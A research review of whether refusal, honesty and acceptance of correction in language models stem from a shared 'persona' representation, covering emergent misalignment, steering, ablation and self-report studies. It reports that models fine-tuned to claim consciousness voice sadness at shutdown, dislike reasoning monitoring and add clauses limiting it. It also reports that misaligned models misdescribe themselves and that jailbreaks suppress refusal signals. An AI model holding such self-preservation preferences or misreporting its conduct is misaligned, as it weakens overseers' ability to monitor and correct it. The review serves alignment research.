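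A further task shows the same split, but it probably measures the same preference as the choice between two AI systems, so it is weaker confirmation than it appears. Each model saw one of its own answers to a question beside an alternative and had to choose which it would be more likely to give. The insecure-code model chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and only 14% of the time when it was harmful, while the finance model chose 99% of its most harmful answers. Harmful answers were always paired with harmless alternatives, and vice versa, so a model that always picked the harmless option would produce the insecure-code pattern without recognizing its own answers.

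Weckauff and colleagues also extracted two directions from each model's internal representations, one from harmful versus harmless answers and one from self-assessments as misaligned versus aligned. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every model. The researchers take this as a sign that the model encodes conduct and self-assessment independently. But the directions were just as close to perpendicular in the coherent models, so the angle can't explain why self-report and conduct agree in some models and not in others. The directions also come from very different outputs, full answers and short ratings, and a persona active at an earlier layer could influence both directions.

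The directions for harmful behavior were similar across the two groups. The medical model's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 with those of the legal and security models, about as high as the similarities among the three coherent models (0.65 to 0.81). So models that misbehave through similar internal states can describe themselves in opposite ways. This is a problem for monitoring a model by asking it about itself. The implications for the persona account are less clear, since a harmful character need not think of itself as harmful.

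### Training on self-description alone

When training on examples of bad behavior changes both a model's behavior and its self-description, it may have altered each separately. Training on statements about the self removes this problem. GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on 600 short examples in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings while still calling itself an AI. They then tested 20 preferences that the examples did not mention.

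The model now sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, disliked having its reasoning monitored, and wanted more autonomy and a lasting memory. It also said it deserved moral consideration. It did not clearly change its view of safety testing by simulated attackers, or start wanting a physical body. Control models trained on other claims, such as being a toaster or not being conscious, did not show the same broad shift. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed in the same direction, but less.

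Instructing GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning to act as though it were conscious shifted it in the same direction as the fine-tuning did, but much further. This suggests that the fine-tuning worked like a mild instruction to play a part, which fits the persona account. A reader commenting on the researchers' post suggested instead that, because people widely connect consciousness with moral standing, a model that accepts that it is conscious can infer, without any change of character, that it deserves privacy and survival.

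Most of the 20 preferences are statements the model makes about itself. The clearest change in conduct came when a simulated user asked for help with a proposal to monitor AI systems' reasoning. The model sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring, but did so openly and only when invited to contribute. Chua and colleagues did not see the models sabotage tasks, and the models stayed helpful even when they said a task conflicted with their preferences. The training thus changed what the model said about correction far more than whether it accepted correction.

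Weckauff and colleagues used the same 600 examples to train models that had already learned to give bad financial, medical or sports advice. These claims of consciousness reduced the share of harmful answers, but 600 denials of consciousness reduced it about as much, so what the statements asserted can't explain both reductions. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that both datasets may strengthen the ordinary Assistant persona because they show the assistant speaking as an AI about its own nature. When they trained models on the claims first and the bad advice second, the models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice, but gave about the same share of harmful answers.

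A third experiment rewarded a broader kind of self-description. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) used reinforcement learning to make five small models express feelings, intentions and self-awareness in answer to 90 questions such as "Do you want to continue existing?" They reasoned that extra training damages a model whatever its content, so they also trained copies with the rewards reversed and subtracted one set of scores from the other to cancel out the damage. The expressive models did better on questions that invite sycophancy but worse on a test of truthful answers.

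So training on self-description can affect conduct, though here two behaviors that a conscientious persona should improve together moved in opposite directions. The comparison doesn't show which copies changed, since a gap in truthfulness could mean that the expressive copies got worse or that the machine-like ones got better. A model that claims feelings also isn't necessarily more conscientious. The most needed test of the shared-persona hypothesis is to train a model to describe itself as conscientious and then measure refusal, honesty and acceptance of correction, and none of these experiments did that.

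### Links that don't need a persona

Developers train models on what to say about themselves, and a stock answer can look like self-knowledge. Ishikawa and colleagues cite an early set of rules that forbade a chat model to claim preferences, feelings or opinions. Safe conduct and a careful self-description can then correlate across models because the same developers trained both, as can two separately trained safe behaviors. If safe conduct and self-description change together, that is better evidence of a shared persona representation, but bad fine-tuning could weaken a stock answer and a habit of refusing at the same time.

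Indirect questions help because they probably can't be answered with a rehearsed sentence. In one of Vaugrante and colleagues' formats, the prompt assigned one language to "harmful" and another to "harmless", and the model showed its choice by answering an unrelated question in one of the two languages. The format affected the results. The trivia models rated themselves as strongly harmful when choosing between two words, and as least harmful when giving a number.

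A model trained on bad answers may also pick up a negative tone, or a distorted way of using rating scales, that affects all its judgments, including those about itself. Weckauff and colleagues had their models rate the harmfulness of other models' answers. The finance model, whose self-description matched its conduct most closely, rated entirely harmless answers about two points too high on the five-point scale. Its harsh self-rating is therefore weaker evidence that it can describe its own conduct accurately. All the models tended to rate harmless answers too high and harmful ones too low, which could just be a drift toward the middle of the scale. A useful control would be to ask a fine-tuned model about failings unrelated to its training. If it also calls itself boring and clumsy, a negative tone is the more likely cause of its harsh self-description.

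Accurate self-reports can mislead too, because a model with separate mechanisms may describe each of them correctly. Suppose that the toy model with separate mechanisms sums itself up by the average of its three scores:

$$d = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + s_3}{3}.$$

If fine-tuning damages only refusal, so that $s_1$ falls to 0.4, the self-rating $d$ falls to 0.8. An experimenter who measured refusal and asked one general question about safety would see both fall, and might conclude that a persona had changed. Asking about each trait separately would show that the model still accurately described itself as honest. The same kind of accurate self-report is enough to explain why Betley and colleagues' models described the policy they had learned.

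Finally, a model may describe itself inaccurately. When Anthropic tested ways to make models more honest, its best fine-tuning method raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and careful prompting brought it to 65%. So researchers can't assume a model's account of itself is true, even after honesty training.

Researchers can also check a model's self-descriptions against internal measurements, though two studies of claims about consciousness disagree. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that suppressing features related to deception and role-play in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model made it claim experiences much more often, and amplifying them had the opposite effect. That could mean the model's usual denials are insincere, or that these features affect how readily it makes any claim about itself. In *No Reliable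 Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026), three types of classifier trained on the activations of Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. Claims about conduct are easier to check, because researchers can compare a model's claim that it refuses dangerous requests with what it does.

### When the link is missing

A persona could control a model's behavior while having little influence on its answers about itself. Suppose that the self-description $d$ mixes the strength of the persona, $p^\top x$, with a fixed answer $t$ from training:

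$$d = a\,(p^\top x) + (1 - a)\,t.$$

With $a = 0.05$ and $t = 1$, a drop in the persona from 1 to 0 lowers the self-description only from 1 to 0.95. The model could lose both refusal and honesty and still call itself safe. Heavy training on questions such as "What are you?" would make $a$ small, and developers have the most reason to train on these questions.

The question can also change which persona answers it. Some fine-tuned models misbehave mainly when a prompt resembles their bad training data, so a plain question about values may elicit the ordinary Assistant persona, which truthfully describes itself as aligned. This might explain some of the inverted models, especially the one fine-tuned on insecure code. An experimenter could check by putting the self-description question in the format of the bad training data. If the model then picks the misaligned description, it had a misaligned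 persona that the original question did not elicit.

A bad character doesn't have to describe itself as bad. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a coherent model can call itself misaligned without access to its internal states, by answering as a malicious assistant would. By the same logic, a deceitful assistant would call itself safe, and so would one that gives reckless legal advice and believes itself an excellent lawyer. The persona account therefore predicts that self-description will change with character, but it predicts the direction only if researchers specify the character beforehand. Otherwise, the coherent and the inverted models both fit the account, and neither supports it much.

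## Whether the shared representation is a persona

Even if refusal, honesty and acceptance of correction share a cause, and an experimenter has found its direction, that direction might represent something other than a persona, such as danger, goodness and badness in general, or a writing style. It might also reflect the chat format or a change that any fine-tuning would produce.

Each of these alternatives makes a prediction that the persona account does not:

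| What the direction might represent | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Recognition of harm | The model's judgment of whether a request is dangerous changes together with its conduct, and harmless traits stay the same |
| Good or bad in general (valence) | The direction responds to anything good or bad, such as a true or false statement, and treats two equally good characters alike |
| Writing style | Rewriting an answer in another tone, with the same content, changes the direction's strength |
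| Chat formatting | The effect disappears when the same character speaks in a story or a letter |
| Side effect of fine-tuning | Harmless fine-tuning shifts the direction as much as harmful fine-tuning does |

### Style, topic and the Assistant

The subspace that Nadaf held out of the model during fine-tuning came from descriptions of reckless and careful writers, who presumably also differ in how they write. Nadaf therefore used the same method to build subspaces for style, from 12 contrasts such as formal versus casual, and for topic, from 12 contrasts of subject matter.

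In a first comparison, style looked like a better candidate than persona for a shared representation. Style subspaces from different fields overlapped by 0.801 on average, compared with 0.513 for persona and 0.455 for topic. Nadaf argues that this overlap mostly measures how little a contrast changes from field to field, and formal writing differs from casual writing in much the same way in medicine and in code.

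A more relevant question is whether the persona directions lie inside the style directions. To answer it, Nadaf merged the four fields into one eight-dimensional core for each kind of contrast and computed

$$X = \frac{1}{8}\,\big\lVert U_{\text{persona}}^\top U_{\text{style}} \big\rVert_F^2,$$

where the columns of each $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the core. $X$ is 1 if the two cores coincide and about 0.0016 if they are random. It was 0.182 for style and 0.097 for topic, both below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf had set in advance. About 82% of the persona core therefore lies outside this style core. Other style contrasts might capture more of it, for example one between advice with and without warnings.

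The persona subspace also overlapped with the model's Assistant direction, with an average cosine of 0.565 at three layers, so removing the subspace might have worked by disturbing ordinary Assistant behavior. Nadaf took the Assistant direction out of the subspace and repeated the experiment, and the misalignment rate was again 0.0%. This rules out that explanation, but it also means that the effect doesn't depend on the part of the subspace most clearly linked to character.

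Nadaf lists no control for harm or valence, but representations of danger or of good and bad would also differ between the reckless and careful descriptions. One useful control would describe two writers who differ only in harmless ways, such as a shy one and a boisterous one. Another would mention danger without attributing it to the writer.

In a further experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model while preventing its weights from changing along a related set of directions. When the prompt asked the model to play a bad character, its preference for answers that fit the character fell from 9.31 to 3.50 on a log-probability scale. With a random set of directions, the preference was 9.56. The persona account predicts that the model would get worse at portraying a bad character, but a damaged representation of harm might have the same effect. Nadaf did not measure how far these weight directions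 overlap with the persona subspace.

### Why OpenAI called its latent a persona

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for calling latent 10 in GPT-4o a "toxic persona". The latent was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It was also strongly active on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to adopt a persona. When they steered GPT-4o with it, the answers sounded like those of a comically evil character.

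The response to role-play prompts is the most informative of these, because we would not particularly expect a detector of violent language to respond to instructions to play a part. Wang and colleagues also noticed that many of the top latents stay active over long stretches of a document, on words with no obvious connection to the concept. A representation of the speaker should behave this way, but so would a representation of tone or genre.

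Wang and colleagues summarize the texts that activate the latent as "toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships", which describes a topic as well as a speaker. The other nine latents that controlled misalignment look even less like characters. Six concern sarcasm or similar styles, such as understatement and scathing reviews, and three concern fiction and first-person narration. They call the three strongest sarcasm latents "sarcastic persona" latents, partly because, in chat data, these are most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant, but a latent for sarcastic tone would also be active on those instructions.

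An experimenter could better test the "persona" label by steering with latent 10 and measuring traits unrelated to toxicity, such as the speaker's tastes or claimed occupation. If those traits changed in a consistent way, "persona" would describe the latent better than "toxic language".

### Tracing the features to web documents

If misaligned personas come from pre-training, the texts that activate these features should contain misaligned characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for these characters using four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security and another on good answers in the same field, then compared the two copies with a sparse autoencoder. This comparison should largely cancel out shifts that any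 fine-tuning in the field would cause.

Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to safety, and many tracked prompt or conversation structure. But in all four models, the harmful training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

Vetter and colleagues steered with 126 chosen features, and 25 produced coherent misaligned answers. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, which they call "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The best features in the other three models reached 35%, 25% and 16%. As a control, they steered three of the models with features drawn at random from those that had shifted most. The random features averaged at most 0.2% misalignment at their best setting, while the chosen ones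 averaged 2.2% to 4.6%.

They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated 23 of these features. The documents came from a public collection because the four models' training data is not public. Many of the top documents described villains, often on fan pages about fictional characters. Others concerned domination and coercive control, and the top documents for the sarcasm features were mocking texts on many subjects.

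The villains fit the persona account, but some of the other documents fit a harm signal better. The texts about domination included first-person accounts of abuse, some of them possibly written by victims. A feature for a cruel speaker should be less active on a victim's account than a feature for cruelty as a subject. Villains were also likely to turn up because Vetter and colleagues favored features whose descriptions already mentioned jailbreaks, toxicity or manipulation.

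Vetter and colleagues turned the documents into questions and answers while keeping the human wording, but fine-tuning on these did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When a language model wrote new question-and-answer pairs on the same themes, the rate reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. Both the themes and the form of the text therefore matter. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pre-training to the assistant role, and that model-written answers do this more efficiently than web prose.

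### Recognizing harm without refusing

The harm account needs a representation of harm that is distinct from the refusal it causes. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. At the last token of the user's request, the models' activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the whole input, which includes formatting markers after the request, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

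The directions extracted at these two places had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, yet steering along either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", so it had changed the model's judgment. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", so it had mainly encouraged the model to decline.

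The same question could help distinguish a persona from a harm signal. A villain knows that poisoning a water supply is harmful and helps anyway. If steering along a supposed persona direction makes the model comply while it still judges the request harmful, the direction probably doesn't work through recognition of harm. If the judgment changes too, that explanation becomes more plausible. Zhao and colleagues saw both patterns in jailbreaks. Persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered the internal harm signal, whereas other methods mostly lowered the refusal signal. When they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the harm signal hardly changed.

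How separate the harm and refusal directions are depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) reports that in five model families, the two directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and diverge most in the late ones. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports cosine similarities of about 0.90 to 0.95 between the harm directions for English and several Indian languages, so a harm signal can transfer across languages. It also reports that the change that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer.

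A conscientious person refuses to do what seems wrong, so one might expect a conscientious persona to connect refusal with moral judgment. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested this connection in OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each of 42 pairs of matched requests, the experiment copied progressively larger parts of the model's moral representation from one request to the other. The effect on moral judgment kept growing, while the effect on refusal leveled off at about what the harm direction alone produced. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to 0% and left moral judgment almost unchanged.

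This makes a broad conscience an unlikely source of refusal in OLMo-3, but in Llama 3.1 refusal responded to moral content more widely. Refusal in OLMo-3 also seems to come from post-training. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the pre-trained model, whereas the moral representation had formed during pre-training. A persona could still influence refusal, since a new mechanism can respond to an old representation. But Zhong and Li's measurements show no sign of a close geometric link, because the refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to their Assistant Axis in both of their models (−0.12 and −0.06).

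### The layout of a chat

Chat models receive each conversation in a fixed template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Refusal depends partly on this template. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 3 refused 96% of harmful requests in the full template but only 59% without the markers after the request. The other two models they tested still refused more than 80% without those markers. If several safe behaviors depended on the same markers, disrupting how the model processes them would weaken all of those behaviors, whatever character the model was playing.

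The markers can also make unrelated directions look similar. At the marker just before the reply, Reblitz-Richardson found that activations in four models varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 at ordinary words. In 15 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of around $1/\sqrt{15} \approx 0.26$ in absolute value. Reblitz-Richardson's chance thresholds at this marker ranged from 0.41 to 0.51 across the models. A similarity of 0.4 between a refusal direction and an honesty direction would fall below all of these thresholds, even though it would be far above chance in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

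Researchers can avoid this problem by extracting directions from the words of the reply, as Nadaf did. They can also test the directions in text without a chat template, such as a novel in which one character asks another for help. A persona representation should track the character who is asked for help there too.

### Good and bad according to the current character

Valence is harder to separate from a persona, because a character's values determine what counts as good. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied this in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They repeatedly had each model choose between two tasks and calculated a preference score for each task from the choices. Then they trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations, which gave them a "preference vector".

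The vector predicted preferences for tasks on new topics and distinguished true statements from false ones. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma towards one task and away from the other, it chose the favored task in about 1% to about 99% of cases, depending on the steering. Steering along the vector also affected whether the model refused harmful requests. Under a test that looks for one direction behind many behaviors, the vector would be a strong candidate for a persona representation.

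But the vector does not identify which character is speaking. When Gemma played the Assistant, harmful responses scored 4.52 points lower on the vector than harmless ones. When Gemma played an evil character, they scored 1.15 points higher. Scores from a probe based on a separate text-encoding model did not reverse, so the wording of the conversation alone is less likely to explain the reversal. Steering with the vector on open-ended questions seemed to make the evil character more evil and a contrarian character more contrarian, but it did not make the Assistant measurably more evil.

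One way to put this is that the vector carries the value $V_c(a)$ that the current character $c$ gives to an option $a$. Steering adds an amount $k$ to that value, while a change of character replaces the function that produces it:

$$\text{steering: } V_c(a) + k, \qquad\qquad \text{new character: } V_{c'}(a).$$

If an intervention raises the value a model places on every option by the same amount, the options stay in the same order, but a new character can rank them differently. Ranking a large set of options before and after an intervention would therefore help distinguish a change in persona from a change in valence. The set should include harmless options, such as writing about cheese and writing about trains.

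The experiment also supports part of the persona account. The model's preferences changed with its character, and the same internal direction tracked them. Gilg and colleagues trained probes on seven characters, and every probe predicted the other characters' preferences better than the similarity between their preferences could explain. The Assistant's probe had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil character's preferences, although those preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's. The probe's correlation is low, so the characters share only some of their machinery. A persona may well set the values in these models, and a common valence direction may pass them on to behavior.

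### What any fine-tuning does

Much of what changes during harmful fine-tuning also changes during harmless fine-tuning. Nadaf trained one copy of a model on a mixture of bad data from four fields and another on an equal amount of harmless data. The bad data raised the log-probability of a set of misaligned answers by an average of 128.2 nats (units of the natural logarithm), and the harmless data raised it by 115.2. But a judge model rated 26.9% of the first copy's answers as misaligned and only 1.0% of the second's, so a rise in log-probability alone does not show that training has activated a bad persona.

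In several families of open models, narrow fine-tuning shifts the vectors for dozens of characters in roughly one direction, whether or not the model becomes misaligned. This common shift can't by itself be evidence of a corrupted persona. In the models compared so far, misalignment was more common when the Assistant's vector had moved further than the other characters' vectors, but only the Qwen family had enough models for a meaningful significance test. Steering against the common shift still reduced misalignment in the Qwen models, so the shift may contribute to misalignment even though it also occurs in models that stay aligned.

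Loss of safety training can't be the whole reason that fine-tuning on bad advice makes a model broadly misaligned. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. They also saw some misaligned answers after a few steps of fine-tuning on harmless text written by humans, though these models had become slightly incoherent. A study of shared causes therefore needs a comparison model fine-tuned on good examples of the same kind, as in Vetter and colleagues' design.

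Nadaf tried a stricter control, in which the training code was identical and only its stated purpose differed. On the persona account, insecure code written for a security course is not evidence of a malicious author. In 69% of groups of test questions, the first training step pushed the model further towards misaligned answers when the code had no such stated purpose. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared. After 375 steps, the models trained on code written for a course gave misaligned answers at least as often as the others. The stated purpose had a detectable effect on the first step, but most of that step's effect did not depend on it.

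### What would justify the word

A persona includes many traits unrelated to safety, such as a tone of voice, favorite foods, a profession and opinions about music. To call a shared representation a persona, researchers need evidence that it links safe behavior to traits like these, and that the behavior and traits all switch together when the character changes.

Some existing results come close to showing that the shared representation is a persona. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen away from the Assistant, it changed its name, its occupation and its account of being an AI, none of which is a safety behavior. Li, Dai and colleagues found that a direction derived from unpopular tastes in art and music resembled one derived from bad medical advice. A harm signal would not explain that resemblance, because unpopular tastes don't hurt anyone. Valence might explain it, though, because bad taste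 and bad advice are both bad.

Value-neutral traits make a better test. An experimenter could invent a kind character and a cruel one, randomly assign each a favorite food and a hobby, and train the model on descriptions of both. Further training would give the model only the cruel character's food and hobby, with no cruelty in the examples. If the model became less honest and more willing to help with harm, recognition of harm or valence would not easily explain the change. Repeating the experiment on a second model with the characters' tastes swapped would show whether the tastes themselves had any effect.

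The experimenter could then look for a direction that separates the two characters and reverse it in the model that had adopted the cruel one. If the direction represents a persona, reversing it should restore the kind character's tastes in food and hobbies as well as its honesty and refusals. If the safe behaviors returned but the model kept the cruel character's tastes, the direction would more likely represent harm or valence.

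## Combining the tests so that separate mechanisms fail them

A model with separate mechanisms for refusal, honesty and acceptance of correction can pass any single test for a shared persona. An arrangement that passes one test often fails another, so combining tests can reveal more, provided they don't all share the same weakness. The table lists the expected result of each test for each of the four structures. A harm signal is one representation of possible harm that serves several behaviors, and a common gate is one late step through which separate detectors act.

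| Test | Shared persona | Harm signal | Common gate | Separate mechanisms | What passes wrongly | Control that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer along a direction taken from safe and reckless examples | All behaviors shift | All shift | All shift | All shift | A composite direction | Take the direction from one behavior only |
| Ablate that direction | All weaken | All weaken | All weaken | All weaken if the context calls for all of them | A composite direction, or general damage | Give each behavior its own context, and ablate a heavily used but irrelevant direction |
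| Steer or ablate one behavior's direction and score the others | All shift | All shift | All shift if the direction comes from the gate, otherwise one | Only the source behavior shifts | Examples that also differ in other behaviors | Match the examples on every other behavior |
| Use a direction in another language | Several behaviors transfer | Several transfer | Several transfer | Only the source behavior transfers | One mechanism that works in every language | Score a second behavior in the second language |
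| Use a direction in another format or fine-tuned copy | Several transfer | Several transfer | Several transfer | At most the source behavior transfers | A tone or format common to the training sets | Keep the content and change the format |
| Compare conduct with self-description | They change together | No strong prediction | No strong prediction | No strong prediction | Damage to stock answers, or accurate reports on separate mechanisms | Ask about each trait separately and indirectly |
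| Look for changes in harmless traits, such as tastes | Tastes change with safe behavior | Tastes stay | Tastes stay | Tastes stay | A direction for good and bad in general | Swap the characters' tastes in a second model |

If separate mechanisms produce the safe behaviors, a direction taken from one behavior should fail when the experimenter tests it on another. A harm signal passes that test, as a persona representation does, and the test of harmless traits is the best way to tell the two apart. These predictions assume that the model uses only one of these structures, and a model that combined several would give mixed results.

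### Why a second test may add little

A paper that reports both steering and ablation seems to offer two pieces of evidence. How much the second one adds depends on how probable it already was, given the first. Let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be passes on two tests. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a shared persona against separate mechanisms as

$$\frac{P(\text{shared} \mid T_1, T_2)}{P(\text{separate} \mid T_1, T_2)} = \frac{P(\text{shared})}{P(\text{separate})} \cdot \frac{P(T_1 \mid \text{shared})}{P(T_1 \mid \text{separate})} \cdot \frac{P(T_2 \mid T_1, \text{shared})}{P(T_2 \mid T_1, \text{separate})}.$$

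Here is an example with invented numbers. A researcher starts with even odds. Steering passes with probability 0.95 under a shared persona, and with probability 0.7 under separate mechanisms, because a composite direction can pass. After a pass, the probability of a shared persona is 0.58. The researcher then ablates a direction extracted from a different behavior. This test passes with probability 0.8 under a shared persona and 0.2 under separate mechanisms, so a pass brings the odds to

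$$\frac{0.95}{0.7} \cdot \frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 5.4,$$

which is a probability of about 0.84.

Suppose instead that the researcher ablates the same vector used for steering. If that vector is a composite that moved every behavior when added, removing it will probably weaken every behavior too. If this ablation passes with probability 0.95 under a shared persona and 0.9 under separate mechanisms, a pass brings the odds of a shared persona to only 1.4, a probability of about 0.59. Passing ten more tests with the same pass rates would raise that probability only to about 0.70, less than the single ablation with another behavior's direction achieved.

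The example also leaves out the harm signal. If the researcher starts by giving a persona, a harm signal and separate mechanisms a probability of one third each, and a harm signal passes both tests as often as a persona does, then after both tests are passed the probabilities are 0.46 for the persona, 0.46 for the harm signal and 0.08 for separate mechanisms. The results are strong evidence of a common cause, but they don't show whether it is a persona or a harm signal.

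Dependence can be hard to spot, even between calculations that look different. Nadaf tested whether bad training data spread over four fields produces more misalignment than its parts do by comparing the result with two baselines. The first was a model made by adding together the weight changes from four single-field models, and the second was a model trained on harmless data from four fields. The excess was 12.6 nats over the first baseline and 13.0 over the second. Because the baselines were almost equal, Nadaf counts the two comparisons as one check. Two experiments with different vectors can also be dependent if one judge model scores both, because a bias toward a careful tone would affect both results.

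### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists have long had this problem with personality tests. Two questionnaires may agree because they measure the same trait, or because people tend to tick the same side of the page on both. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations in a matrix. The traits have to be theoretically distinct, and the methods might be ratings by parents, peers and teachers (Lancaster University, *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*). The main diagonal of the matrix holds each measure's reliability, which is its agreement with itself.

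Measures of one trait by different methods should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). A high correlation between different traits measured by the same method suggests that the method is producing the agreement. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both criteria to benchmarks of language models' abilities.

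For a persona, conversations can take the place of the people who fill in questionnaires. An experimenter could extract one direction for a conscientious character and one for recognition of harm, once from chat replies and once from short stories, and then measure all four projections in several hundred conversations. Suppose, hypothetically, that the two character directions correlate at 0.6, and that the character and harm directions from chat correlate at 0.8. The character direction from chat then correlates more strongly with a different concept from the same source than with the same concept from another source. Much of what it measures is therefore either harm or the chat format, even though the 0.6 alone looks like convergence. If the two correlations were swapped, the case for a persona would be much better.

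Whether refusal and honesty are one trait or two depends on whether the shared-persona hypothesis is true. If one persona produces both, they measure the same trait and should agree. If separate mechanisms produce them, they are different traits, and strong agreement between them needs another explanation, such as the same judge scoring both. So an experimenter can't decide in advance which correlations should be high. The matrix has to include measures that are distinct from conscientiousness under either hypothesis, such as formality or knowledge of chemistry.

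### A protocol

The following order of work would make it hard for separate mechanisms to pass.

1. Fix the behaviors, questions and thresholds before seeing any results. The list should include refusal, honesty, acceptance of correction and some abilities unrelated to safety. A threshold for "no effect" matters as much as one for an effect. In one of Nadaf's tests, the data could only have revealed effects larger than the range set aside for "no difference", so the null result decided little.

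2. Extract the direction from one behavior, for example from refusals and compliant answers to the same requests, matched for honesty and tone. Then repeat the extraction with new prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that vectors from only 5 to 30 examples vary so much that differences between types of prompt disappear in the noise. The agreement between repeated runs, which Yoo and colleagues measured for their English axis, shows how much similarity to expect when the underlying direction is the same.

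3. Test the direction on behaviors and formats that played no part in the extraction, keeping its strength within the range that the model produces without steering. Compare its effect with that of copying the model's whole state, as Tanyel and Ayvaz propose.

4. Ablate the direction in the unmodified model, with a separate context for each behavior. Reblitz-Richardson did part of this in OLMo-3 with a persona direction included as a control. Removing it changed the model's decision on 1 of 100 new requests. Random directions changed none, and a direction for moral judgment changed 12. This counts against the persona direction as a cause of ordinary refusal in OLMo-3, although the model may represent its character along other directions as well.

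5. Look for selective losses. Remove the refusal direction and measure honesty, then do the reverse, at several depths in the network. Also remove directions in pairs, in case one is a backup for another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe an experiment on mice that shows why. When experimenters briefly silenced the motor-planning area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, it had not recovered by the end of the task's delay. Each half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which experiments on one half alone would not have shown.

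6. Compare rival contents. Build directions for harm, for good and bad in general, and for tone by the same procedure, subtract them from the supposed persona direction, and repeat the tests. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), a direction extracted from task instructions affected both what models did and what they reported about themselves. When the experimenters removed the part that reflected the wording of the instructions, about 88% of the effect on behavior disappeared, and the rest was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on self-report fell by only about 40%. The harmless-trait test belongs here too, because subtracting a harm direction works only if the experimenter has found the right one.

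7. Re-extract the direction after removing it. If the representation has formed again, a behavior that survived the removal isn't evidence that it never depended on the direction. Nadaf found this after editing a model's weights, and also found that the edited model resumed misbehaving at the same size of push as before the edit. A real removal should make the behavior harder to bring back.

A model with separate mechanisms would probably fail the third and fifth steps. If those mechanisms feed a common gate, the model could pass the third, but ablations at different depths should find the separate detectors. A model that relies on a harm signal could pass every step except the sixth.

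The protocol can still reject a true hypothesis. For example, the third step may fail if a single persona affects honesty along one direction and refusal along another.

### Planted controls

None of these steps shows how often the protocol as a whole gives a wrong answer. To measure that, researchers need models whose structure they already know, such as planted controls. A planted control is built with either a shared or a separate design, and analysts try to identify which one without being told.

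Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, ran such a test on small six-layer transformers with four designs. All tasks shared a single bottleneck in the first, each task had its own workspace in the second, the third mixed the two, and the fourth spread the information over many components. They recorded the model's state before the next task was known, gave the model different tasks from that point, and looked for the design that most simply explained all the responses. The method used only activations and responses.

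The method identified 14 of 16 test models correctly. Both errors involved models with separate workspaces, one of which it called shared and the other a mixture. It therefore gave a false "shared" verdict on 1 of the 12 models that were not shared, or 8.3%, which is above the 5% tolerance the researchers had set. But 12 models are too few to measure the rate, which could be below 1% or close to 40%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is under 5% would take 59 such models without a single error. The most worrying result for persona research is that one of only four separate designs passed as shared.

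Ma and colleagues then applied the method to real language models, where a shared design described the data best. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, its description length was 1.292 nats, compared with 1.508 for the next best design. They claim only that a shared design beats the alternatives they tried, on tasks about relations, computer programs and proofs. An experimenter could adapt the method to safety by stopping a conversation and continuing it separately with a harmful request, a question that invites a lie, and a correction from the developer. If one compact summary of the state at the stopping point predicts all three replies as well as three separate summaries do, the replies probably have a common cause.

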